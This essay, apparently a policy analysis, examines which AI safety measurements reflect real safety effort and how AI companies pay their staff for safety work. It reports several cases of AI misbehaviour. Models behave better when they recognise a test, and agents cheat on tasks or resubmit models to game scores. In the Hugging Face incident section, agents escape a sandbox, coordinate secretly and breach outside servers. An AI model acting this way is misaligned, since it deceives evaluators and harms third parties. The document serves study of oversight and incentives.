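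The institute can also put pressure on managers directly. In 1987, the US nuclear regulator shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding that operators had slept on duty. The institute's president then wrote to the owner's board criticising its management, and the company's two most senior executives soon left. But the institute had known about the plant's problems for years before the regulator acted, so good information and a shared interest in safety had not been enough to fix them quickly.

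It is hard to say how much the ratings and premiums have contributed to safety. Unplanned reactor shutdowns became much rarer in the decades after Three Mile Island, but regulation also became stricter, and every US nuclear operator belongs to the institute, so there are no unrated plants for comparison. Large accidents are too rare to settle the question. The number of shutdowns is itself an interim signal, and operators could reduce it by keeping a reactor running when they should stop it.

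## Which AI safety measurements respond to safety effort

An insurer, a regulator or a company's board may want an AI developer to work hard on safety. Like the owner of the chemical plant, they can't judge that work by whether a catastrophe has happened yet. But developers produce many measurements in the meantime, and some of these might serve as the interim test.

The simplest option would be to measure safety work, but it is hard to say what counts. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, 39%, dealt with better ways of using human feedback in training. That training can make a chatbot less offensive, but it also makes the product more useful, so companies would do much of it anyway. Delaney and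 colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear boundary between safety research and research on making models more capable. Companies also leave some of their safety research unpublished.

The table puts seven other candidates to the same five questions. The entries are judgements, and the reasons follow.

| Signal | Does it move with safety effort or capability? | Does it predict the harm? | Who sees it, and at what cost? | Can an outsider verify it? | How easy is it to game? |
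|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests | Mostly capability | It shows how much harm is possible, not how likely it is | The developer and invited testers; expensive | Yes, with full access to the model | Easy, by testing half-heartedly |
| Misbehaviour rates in alignment tests | Effort on some tests, capability on others | Unproven | The developer, and often anyone who can use the model; cheap | The score, yes; how the company got it, no | Easy if the company knows the test |
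| Time testers need to defeat safeguards | Effort, but also the testers' skill | Plausibly, for deliberate misuse | Testers and developer; many expert hours | Yes, by choosing the testers | Harder, if the testers are independent |
| Monitoring coverage | Effort | Only if the monitors work and someone responds | The developer; cheap | Only with internal records | Easy, by choosing what to count |
| Incidents and near misses | Prevention lowers the count and detection raises it | More directly than the others | The developer, and sometimes the victim; detection is costly | Sometimes, after an investigation | Very easy, by not looking |
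| Safety cases | Effort, mixed with skill at argument | As well as the argument holds up | The developer and reviewers; much expert time | In part | Moderately easy, by leaving out weak points |
| Completion of promised procedures | Effort to complete them | Weakly | The developer, and outsiders if it publishes the results; cheap | Usually | Easy, by doing the minimum or changing the promise |

### Dangerous capabilities

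A dangerous-capability test examines whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The evaluation nonprofit METR, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), reviewed the safety policies of twelve developers and found capability thresholds in nine. When a model reaches such a threshold, the policy calls for stronger safeguards. Like a measurement of the explosive material in a plant's tanks, the test shows how much care is needed but not how much the team is taking.

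Rewarding developers for low scores on tests of hazardous knowledge would mostly reward them for building weak models. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) measured the correlation between chat models' ranking by general capability and their ranking on various safety tests, where 100% means the two rankings are identical and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. For three tests of knowledge relevant to weapons and cyberattacks, scored so that less knowledge counts as safer, the correlations were between −81% and −88%, so more capable models tended to rank as less safe.

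Safety effort can lower a model's dangerous capabilities, because developers can try to remove the relevant knowledge. But a developer could also get a reassuring result by making little effort to find out what the model can do. In seven of the twelve policies that METR reviewed, the developer says it intends to bring out a model's full capabilities in testing.

The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of one coding model, distinguishes these capabilities from propensities, meaning what a model tends to do. Propensities are closer to what safety training is meant to change. According to the report, they are hard to measure because realistic tests are hard to design.

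### How quickly safety work improves a score

Alignment tests measure how often a model misbehaves, such as by lying under pressure or flattering a user who is wrong. The most direct evidence that these rates respond to safety work comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026). In the study, AI agents tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, mostly in small open models. For up to 48 hours, the agents repeatedly proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on a single chip and looked at the scores.

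The scores improved for all ten kinds of misbehaviour. In each case the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to larger models, and mostly carried over to longer conversations in which another AI system tried to provoke the misbehaviour.

Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the automated score is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

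On three of the seven failures, no idea proposed by a human improved the safety score without harming the model's general abilities. A qualified person can therefore do a day's honest work without improving the score they would be paid for, just as one in five careful inspection teams fails the interim test.

The greater danger is that a good score may take too little work. In another experiment, an agent spent about 60 hours choosing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, one of Anthropic's large models. This version had received only some initial alignment training. After training on about 2,400 examples, it scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. Chen and colleagues caution that they trained on and measured the same ten failures, so the result doesn't directly apply to alignment overall. But if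 a company can get nearly the same score with less than three days' work, the score is poor evidence that it did the full alignment training.

The study by Chen and colleagues also suggests how a principal could make the shortcut harder. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise to others. So the researchers scored each method on three to five benchmarks at once and combined the results with a geometric mean, which is zero if the model fails to improve on even one of them. They also kept one benchmark hidden as a further check.

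### Scores that rise with capability

Some safety scores improve without any safety work. Ren and colleagues found in 2024 that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks they examined closely tracked general capability. The correlation with capability was 81% for a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions and 82% for a test of moral knowledge. They warned that companies could present more capable models as safer ones, a practice they called "safetywashing".

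Paying for a score like this is expensive. Suppose a company's next model will pass a truthfulness test with probability 0.95 if the company works hard on safety, and 0.9 if it doesn't, because the new model knows more either way. If the safety work costs *c*, the smallest bonus for passing that makes the work worthwhile is 20*c*. Expected pay is then 19*c*, compared with 2*c* for the interim test at the plant.

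Results differed on the other half of the benchmarks. More capable models were more likely to flatter users, with a correlation of −67% between capability and the safety score. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, had only a weak negative correlation with capability. Scores on *PropensityBench* (2025), a later test of whether models tend towards dangerous behaviour, had a correlation with capability of only about 10%.

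A low correlation rules out one explanation for a good score, but it doesn't show that safety effort produced the score, which might instead reflect chance or a quirk of the test. Two studies from 2026 suggest this is a real problem.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) evaluated up to 22 models on four safety tests for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with tools. In one test, a model reads records of what other agents did and judges which are unsafe. The headline score combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. About 53% of the records are unsafe, so a model that always answers "unsafe" catches all of them and is right 53% of the time. It would score 0.69 out of 1, beating five of the 21 real models with valid results.

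The choice of test also changes which models look safe, so a company choosing its own measure could easily find one that made its models look good. Llama-3.1-8B ranked first of 18 models at not carrying out harmful tasks and last at recognising harmless records as harmless. The link with capability also depended on the scoring. Models with more general knowledge were much better at judging records when the score gave equal weight to safe and unsafe ones (a correlation of 0.71), but hardly better at recognising the safe ones (0.16).

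Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks that claim to measure the same aspect of safety often ranked the models quite differently. Scores on one widely used bias test agreed more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. Desai and colleagues also find that it is often the only bias test companies report when they release a model, even though Ren and colleagues had warned about part of it two years earlier.

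"Bias" and "safety" can each reasonably mean several things, so weak agreement between tests that share a label doesn't prove that any of them is bad. A principal who wants less of a particular behaviour should therefore choose a test of that behaviour rather than rely on the label.

A principal could also correct for capability, much as Holmstrom's machine owner allows for a broken part that wasn't the repairman's fault. The principal could compare a model only with others of similar capability, or test the same model before and after safety training, as Chen and colleagues did. With the second method, a company could look better by starting from an unusually badly behaved model. None of these studies compares test scores with harm after release, so even the well-designed tests are only assumed to predict it.

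### Recognised tests and repeated tests

A model may behave well because it has recognised that it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained models not to take covert actions, such as lying to users or secretly underperforming. In OpenAI's o3 model, the rate of such actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested. When the researchers varied this awareness, models misbehaved less if they believed they were in a test. The researchers couldn't rule out that this explained part of the improvement.

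This form of gaming is unusual because the company may have done honest work and still not know what its score means. Chen and colleagues responded by rejecting any method that made their larger models more aware of being tested.

Models can also cheat on the task itself, and testers then have to decide how to score those attempts. METR reported in June 2026 that its estimate of how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete depended on this choice, and it didn't regard the resulting figures as robust. In a dangerous-capability test, counting a cheat as a success can overstate the skill being tested, while counting it as a failure can hide that the model found another way to complete the task.

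A simpler option for companies is to rerun a noisy test. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of their agents' 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those 39, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance.

A good signal can become much less useful if a company can secretly repeat the test. Suppose a company can take a test with the same pass rates as the plant's interim test three times and report only the best result, and that the runs are independent. A careful company then passes with probability 0.992 and a careless one with probability 0.784, so the expected pay needed to motivate care rises from 2*c* to about 4.8*c*. With ten attempts, it rises to about 165*c*. Verifying the reported score therefore tells an outsider very little unless they also know how many times the company ran the test.

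### How long safeguards hold

A company can test its safeguards by recording how long experts take to get past them. The experts can change their approach after each failure, so the company can't prepare for a known set of questions, as it could for a fixed test.

Suppose testers need 40 hours on average to defeat careful safeguards and 10 hours to defeat careless ones, with a constant chance of success in each hour. The principal pays a bonus if the safeguards survive 20 hours of testing. Careful safeguards survive with probability 0.61 and careless ones with probability 0.14, so expected pay is about 1.3*c*, less than under the interim test. If the testers are half as fast, survival is weaker evidence of careful work and expected pay rises to about 1.9*c*. A company paid this way would want slow testers, so someone else should choose them.

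The figures leave out the testers' fees, which may be large. The testers also need to spend their time on attacks that real criminals would use. The measure covers only misuse by people who get round a model's safeguards, not harm that a model causes without anyone asking it to.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an OpenAI dangerous-capability test of their ability to exploit software flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that were supposed to work separately, without internet access, found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. They then searched other companies' systems for solutions to the test.

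The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. The breach did some harm, but it counts as a near miss because agents with that level of access could have done much more.

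The near miss revealed a great deal about OpenAI's precautions:

- In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board, and also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. The people who led the security response in early July didn't know how significant this was.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity. Axios reports that the staff on call decided the test could continue.
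- OpenAI had software for reading its models' written reasoning and flagging misbehaviour, but it wasn't running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.
- The test contained 898 tasks, and none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of them. These made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board during the incident.
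- Agents were far less likely to attack infrastructure when OpenAI later gave them the instructions and software that surround its public chatbot. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold.

Several of these are decisions about effort, such as where to run monitors and when to stop a test. A principal could reward or penalise them directly, without waiting for another breach. The estimate about the monitoring software deserves some caution, though, because OpenAI used what it had learned from the incident to make its monitors better at catching this type of behaviour for its investigation. A monitor should do well on the case its developers have studied most closely.

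### Why a safer company may report more incidents

When OpenAI looked back through earlier training with better monitors, it found misbehaviour that nobody had counted before. Complex cheating and unauthorised communication between agents had both become more common during a training run that contributed to the model responsible for most of the attack. In some cases the training had rewarded agents for using unintended methods.

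Suppose a company's agents seriously overstep their limits 100 times a year, and the company notices 20% of these cases. It then halves the cases to 50 and improves its monitoring so that it notices 80%. Its reported incidents double from 20 to 40. A careless competitor that has 200 cases and notices 5% of them would report only 10, so a bonus for low counts would go to the competitor.

The company could correct the count by dividing it by the detection rate, which gives the true figures of 100 and 50. To estimate that rate, it could plant fake incidents in its systems and see how many its monitors find. The people running the monitors must not know which incidents are fake, and the fakes have to resemble real misbehaviour, including kinds nobody has seen before.

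More safety testing can also produce more near misses. The July breach began in a test meant to help OpenAI decide what safeguards its models needed, and a company that never ran such tests would have avoided this incident. Axios reports that after the breach, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing. Three disclosures within weeks don't establish that the industry became more careless, because companies may have looked harder or become more willing to report what they found.

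Outsiders learned of this incident partly because it had a victim outside OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and attributed it to an autonomous AI system, but didn't know which model was responsible. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network, nobody outside the company could have reported the incident.

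Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then investigated on OpenAI's premises for six days in total. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes it. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, adds that OpenAI set the period the investigators examined, 7 to 13 July. The early warnings in May and June fell outside it.

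METR has since called for deeper investigations into whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR expects a full investigation could take weeks or months, so this kind of evidence is slow and expensive to gather.

Near misses this informative may also be too rare to be a regular basis for pay. One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the incident was a major warning shot and might be the last one we get.

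### Monitoring coverage

The incident suggests a more routine measure, the share of a company's AI activity that it monitors. This share responds directly to effort, and the company can easily calculate it. But it depends on which activity the company includes. Before July, OpenAI monitored many of its main training runs and a large majority of its agents' internal coding work. It could have reported a high figure while leaving out the tests that led to the breach.

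OpenAI has since made monitoring compulsory whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or testing. For its most advanced models, the rule also covers everyday tool use. A rule like this is easier to check than an average because a single unmonitored test would break it.

To stop misbehaviour, a company must monitor the activity where it occurs, detect it, and act on the alert. If a company monitors 90% of its risky activity, its monitors catch 80% of the serious misbehaviour there, and staff act on half of the alerts, it stops only 36% of the serious misbehaviour. The alert of 27 June shows why the staff's response matters. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alerts are false. An outside inspector could test this by running an unannounced drill and timing the response.

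The second figure, the share of misbehaviour that the monitors catch, can fall without any change in what the company does. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor. If the share caught dropped from 80% to 40%, the company in the example would stop only 18% of misbehaviour, while still reporting 90% coverage. Anyone paying for coverage should therefore also pay for regular tests of whether the monitors work.

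### Written arguments and promised procedures

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A developer can use it to combine all the other signals and explain what each contributes. Reviewers can also challenge specific parts of it, such as an assumption that no agent can reach the internet.

But a developer can make a careful, honest safety case that is still wrong. OpenAI had tested and validated the isolated environment it used for the July evaluations, so it could truthfully have cited those tests in a safety case. The agents escaped by combining flaws that nobody had known about.

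Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, expect this problem to grow as companies hand more safety research to AI systems. They argue that much of this research involves judgements that are hard to check, so a safety assessment could look compelling and give a company unjustified confidence while containing a critical error that neither people nor AI systems notice. They don't estimate how often this would happen, but the possibility is a good reason not to make pay depend on whether reviewers find a safety case convincing. A principal could instead pay reviewers for each serious flaw they find, as the plant's owner might pay for finding a crack.

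Outsiders can most easily check whether a company did what it promised. Nine of the twelve policies in METR's review specify when or how often the company will test its models, and an auditor could compare those promises with dated records. Conditions for halting a release also appear in nine of the policies. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so some of these promises now have legal force.

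A completed procedure is much weaker evidence about harm. A company can run every promised test on schedule but do each one badly. It can also change the promise, since all twelve policies allow updates. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, two months after METR reviewed it. New evidence may justify such changes, but a principal who pays for kept promises needs a say in what is promised. These payments work best for simple steps that would be serious to skip, such as turning on the monitors before a test begins.

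### The release that OpenAI called off

In September 2026, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. OpenAI thus treated an alignment test as a reason to give up a product launch.

Outsiders can check a company's decision to give up a release, but not the test behind it. Giving up a release costs the company money, so the decision is better evidence that it took the result seriously than a statement would be.

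Outsiders can confirm that the model didn't go on sale, but without OpenAI's records they can't confirm how often it overstepped its limits, what result would have been acceptable, or whether OpenAI had released an earlier model that did equally badly. They also can't tell whether commercial reasons contributed to the decision, or how much the company still uses the model internally.

The decision is also weak evidence of how hard OpenAI worked to make the model safe. Poor alignment training could produce a failed test, but so could good training followed by an unusually demanding test. The decision is better evidence of effort in testing, because the company had to run the test and accept an unwelcome result. A regulator or insurer that penalised OpenAI for the failure would treat it worse than a competitor that had never run the test.

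## Paying the staff of AI companies for safety work

AI companies pay their staff largely in shares, so a bonus for careful safety work has to outweigh any loss employees take if that work lowers the share price. An evaluator who reports a serious flaw in a model may reduce the value of his own shares.

### What staff earn now

Jacobs reports in *OpenAI's employee compensation dwarfs every major tech IPO* that OpenAI's share-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across a staff of about 4,000. That was 34 times the usual figure for a large technology company before its stock market listing. OpenAI also stopped requiring new employees to stay six months before they could keep any of their shares.

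In August 2025, OpenAI announced extra bonuses for about 1,000 researchers and engineers, including safety staff. Sakshi Post's *OpenAI Awards Million-Dollar Bonuses to Employees* reports that the company would pay them quarterly over two years, in cash, shares or both. The amounts varied with role and seniority, and top researchers could expect several million dollars and engineers hundreds of thousands. Chief executive Sam Altman attributed the bonuses to competition for technical staff. Bonuses like these encourage people to stay without giving them any extra reason to be careful.

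Anthropic filed a prospectus in October 2026, before its shares began trading on Nasdaq. Its employees receive restricted stock units, which turn into shares when the employee meets certain conditions. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* (2026) describes two. The first, for most awards, was that the employee stay four years. The second counted as "performance-based" but required only that the registration statement for the listing take effect. Until then, a flaw serious enough to postpone the listing would have delayed everyone's shares.

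The executives' stock units had the same listing condition. Financial Express (2026) reports that chief executive Dario Amodei's 2025 pay was $17.96 million, including a $654,167 salary and about $13.3 million in stock units and options. The options vested monthly, and the stock units vest quarterly. None of the conditions Financial Express lists concerns safety, though the board could still consider safety when deciding how much to award. Anthropic can recover executives' pay if it has to restate its accounts. A safety failure discovered years later wouldn't trigger that rule unless it also required a restatement.

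Microsoft came closer to paying for safety in the fiscal year that ended in June 2025, when it first used security as one measure in setting executive pay (GeekWire, 2025). The German article *Microsoft-Aktie dreht auf* reports that chief executive Satya Nadella's cash bonus was based 70% on financial results and 30% on the board's assessment of operations. If security counted only in the operational assessment, and had determined all of it, it would have accounted for about $3.4 million of Nadella's $96.5 million in pay. Neither article reports whether the pay link improved Microsoft's security. The board also credited Nadella with new security initiatives that year, which would make it hard to isolate any effect of the pay.

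Other companies have begun to include AI in executive pay. Haggerty (2026), in *AI in Incentive Plans*, reviewed about 2,500 public companies' proxy statements, the documents in which they explain executive pay to shareholders. Only 58 companies included AI, and 12% of those had a separate measure for it. Most rewarded adoption, new capabilities or wider changes to the business. One company included managing AI risks among an executive's personal goals.

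AI goals carry modest but not trivial weight in the executive pay plans that Batish and Gordon describe in *AI as a Performance Metric*. Juniper Networks based 10% of its annual executive plan on winning business from AI. The chip maker Qorvo based 20% of a long-term award on using AI tools for productivity. Ralph Lauren planned to replace its citizenship and sustainability measures with ones for AI literacy. These companies don't develop the most advanced models, but Holmstrom and Milgrom's warning about paying for one task at the expense of another applies to them too, because an executive who earns more by deploying AI quickly loses money by stopping to check it.

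### When a finding delays a release

Suppose an OpenAI employee holds $1.5 million in shares. If a safety finding delays a release and lowers the shares' value by 2%, he loses $30,000. This loss adds to the cost of effort, as the inspection team's quarrels with the production manager do in the running example. Careful work raises his chance of passing the interim test by 0.4, so a bonus for passing must reach $75,000 to offset the loss. He would need a further bonus for the work itself.

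This assumes that careful work always causes a delay. If it does so only one time in ten, his expected loss is $3,000, and a $7,500 bonus is enough to make him look for flaws. But once he finds one, reporting it costs him the full $30,000, so a bonus for looking carefully may still leave him with a good reason to say nothing.

Many people at Anthropic have much more at stake. After the listing, NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* put the combined holdings of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at an estimated $232 billion, and each co-founder's stake at more than $20 billion. It is unclear whether the $232 billion includes the seven founders' stakes, so the table shows both possibilities.

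| Holder | Value of shares | Loss if they fall 2% | Interim-test bonus that offsets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI employee with one average year's award | $1.5 million | $30,000 | $75,000 |
| Average Anthropic employee, if the total includes founders | At most $17 million | $350,000 | $870,000 |
| Average Anthropic employee, if it doesn't | $44 million | $880,000 | $2.2 million |
| Anthropic co-founder | $20 billion | $400 million | $1 billion |

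Individual holdings vary widely around these averages, because people who joined early probably own far more than recent recruits. A bonus that matters to a new researcher may therefore be negligible to the manager who decides whether to act on the researcher's finding.

Shares also give their owners a reason to prevent disasters. If a disaster would make the shares worthless, and careful work cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points, as at the chemical plant, that work is worth $1,500 to someone who holds $1.5 million in shares. A delay that lowers the share price by 2% costs the same person $30,000. However many shares someone owns, they gain from such a delay only if it cuts the risk of losing everything by more than about two percentage points. The share price also doesn't reflect harm to other people that the company would never have to pay for, which is Shavell's judgment-proof problem.

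The 2% is only an illustration, and some delays may cost shareholders nothing. Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model in April 2026 because of the model's hacking abilities, and still raised a record $81.3 billion when it went public later that year. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told NPR that Anthropic held Mythos back when it felt ahead of its competitors. A company that is behind might expect a delay to cost it more.

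Staff don't care only about money, either. In July 2026, more than a thousand people at leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development of the most advanced models, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. Many of them presumably own shares in their companies. But an industry-wide slowdown wouldn't drive customers to a rival, so supporting one may cost an employee less than reporting a flaw in his company's next model.

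### Cash for risk evaluators

A company could avoid much of this conflict by paying its risk evaluators, the people who judge whether a model is safe to build or release, entirely in cash. They would then lose nothing directly when a warning lowered the share price.

Young companies often pay in shares because they are short of cash. That is now a weaker objection to paying in cash, at least for Anthropic. Replacing share awards of $1.5 million a year for each of 100 evaluators would cost $150 million a year. Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments in June 2026, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

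If a company pays its safety evaluators in cash instead of shares, it has to decide who counts as an evaluator. This is hard because the engineer who designs a test, the manager who interprets it and the executive who approves the release all influence the decision. If only the engineer is paid in cash, the other two still have a financial reason to discount the engineer's warning. Good engineers may also not want to move into evaluation if it means giving up valuable shares.

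Share ownership can discourage evaluators from reporting serious flaws, even if, as some supporters argue, it makes their warnings more convincing because warnings then cost them money. Suppose ten models in a hundred have a serious flaw. Evaluators with cash salaries report all ten and raise ten false alarms, so half their warnings are right. Evaluators with shares keep quiet when they have doubts, so they report five of the flaws and raise one false alarm, and five in six of their warnings are right. Managers can investigate doubtful warnings from the first group, but they won't know to investigate the five flaws that the second group didn't report.

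The argument for shares is therefore strongest at a company whose managers would ignore a warning from an evaluator who loses no money by giving it. Shares may also help an evaluator's colleagues see him as one of them and so accept a decision that costs everyone money. A company could rely less on this loyalty by deciding in advance which results will stop a release, though no list will cover every possible result.

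An evaluator who switches to a cash salary also keeps any shares he already owns. Anthropic's employees, other than the founders, could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading. An evaluator who sold that much would still have most of his wealth in the company. Some employees have pledged shares to charity. An evaluator who had pledged 80% of his would personally bear only a fifth of any fall in the price, though he might still worry about the charity's loss.

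A more extreme idea is to pay evaluators nothing until events prove them right, and then award a huge prize. People without savings couldn't take the job. And if the company acts on a warning, it may prevent the disaster that would have proved the warning right. Shares that pay out only if AI proves safe and hugely beneficial would avoid rewarding a reckless release, but they would have the same problems as other pay that depends on a distant final outcome.

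Cash looks like the better choice for the people who test models and report the results, because a missed flaw could do far more harm than a false alarm. A fixed cash salary removes a reason to keep quiet about flaws, but it doesn't reward the tedious work of careful testing, since an evaluator who barely tries earns the same amount.

### Rewards for different kinds of safety work

People who make a model safer and people who judge it need different rewards. Suppose a security engineer strengthens a model's safeguards, and independent testers then measure how long the safeguards last. The engineer's manager could promise him a discretionary bonus for a good result. Under the conditions for credible bonuses described earlier, a promise of $75,000 is believable if the engineer's continued cooperation is worth at least $8,300 a year to the manager. That is far less than such an engineer earns,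 so the company's reputation should be enough to make the promise credible, provided that the manager wants stronger safeguards.

Under a fixed bonus pool, a researcher who knows a better way to test for deception would have a reason to keep it to himself, just as the inspection teams had a reason not to help each other. Sharing the pool equally would remove that reason, but each person in a group of 100 would get only 1% of the money his work earned for the group. Pools seem to suit a few separate teams that have little to teach one another, which is rarely how safety researchers work.

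A bonus for releasing the model, like the one for putting the refurbished tank into service, would barely motivate the security engineer if the company would release a leading model regardless of his results. The evaluators shouldn't get such a bonus, because it would pay them to approve the model. Paying them to block a release would be no better, because they could look for trivial reasons to object. An evaluator who owns shares already has something close to a release bonus.

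Rewarding evaluators with promotions makes them depend on the goodwill of senior managers, who may be waiting to release the model. A promotion can also be hard to interpret. CNBC's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry* reports that in July 2024 OpenAI moved Aleksander Madry, its head of preparedness, to a job on AI reasoning and said he would still work on core AI safety. His colleagues could have seen this as a reward, a punishment or an ordinary change of job, so they would have learned little about how the company rewards safety work.

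Bounties for specific flaws are easier to interpret. In November 2026, OpenAI raised its payments to outside researchers who find security weaknesses in its software. A critical weakness in a core product earns a base payment of up to $30,000, or $100,000 in exceptional cases, and bonuses can bring the total to $172,000, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. Good reports earn more, partly because a reliable demonstration lets OpenAI's engineers reproduce the problem. A careless worker rarely finds a reproducible flaw, and the principal can check it, as with the hairline crack at the plant.

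A $30,000 bounty for staff would just offset the loss on $1.5 million of shares in the earlier example. But an engineer, unlike an outsider, could leave a flaw in his own code and have a friend report it, so the company would have to exclude people who worked on the system and investigate how the flaw got there. Bounties also reward finding flaws but not preventing them. They work less well for a finding such as "this model behaves better when it recognises a test", because experts may disagree about what the evidence shows.

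Deferred shares could discourage people from hiding a flaw. Unlike the inspection team, many AI researchers are rich enough to put a lot of their own money at risk. Suppose OpenAI holds back $300,000 of an employee's $1.5 million award for four years and cancels it if investigators find that he hid a serious flaw. If they would catch him one time in ten, hiding the flaw costs him $30,000 on average, as much as reporting it would. The company doesn't have to pay him anything extra. A hidden test result could easily come to light within the four years.

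The company could also use this power against people who speak out. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said he gave up his shares when he left OpenAI in 2024 so that he could criticise it, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* (2024). Someone outside management would have to decide whether an employee had hidden a flaw. The rules would also have to state clearly that employees could never lose their shares for reporting a flaw to the board or a regulator.

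### When the manager also gains from a release

The plant's owner wants the inspectors to find dangerous welds because she bears the loss if the tank explodes. At an AI company, the manager who judges safety work may own more shares than the person who does it. Dario Amodei held about 245 million Anthropic shares in September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so a one-dollar fall in the share price would cost him about $245 million. A manager with a stake that large might still choose caution, but if she would rather not know about a flaw, she has no reason to keep a promise to reward the person who finds it.

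California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, makes a broader accusation in a suit filed against OpenAI in November 2026. He alleges that the Hugging Face attack was the predictable result of a culture that puts growth and rapid development above safety (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The allegation is untested, but if it is true, a better bonus formula would probably change little under the same managers.

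Safety staff need a principal who wants to hear bad news. At Anthropic, outside shareholders can't force a release, because the founders control 50.1% of the votes on general matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint four of the seven directors, but the seven founders can dissolve it if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders support them. Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita told NPR that founders and employees could join forces against the trustees in a dispute over delaying a model. Both groups would have billions of dollars at stake.

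Amodei pledged at the listing that Anthropic would take as long as it needed to be confident that its systems are safe. He could make that promise more credible by letting people with less to gain from a release set the evaluators' pay.

The safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board consists of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to Reuters. Narasimhan also chairs the committee that oversees executive pay, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports, so he is well placed to propose that part of the executives' pay depend on the safety committee's findings. The safety committee could also take decisions about evaluators' bonuses and dismissals away from the managers whose models the evaluators test.

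The committee's members also have some interest in the share price. Under the policy Anthropic adopted in September 2026, outside directors receive $325,000 a year in stock awards and $100,000 in cash, plus committee fees. The trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, receives a fixed fee. On pay alone, he is a more neutral judge than the committee's members, though he doesn't see the company's daily work.

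### Whether it is safe to report bad results

In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on it. The fullest account of the dispute is The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

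On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and saw that some of them had used disappearing messages to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped METR with its investigation. A week later, OpenAI dismissed all three.

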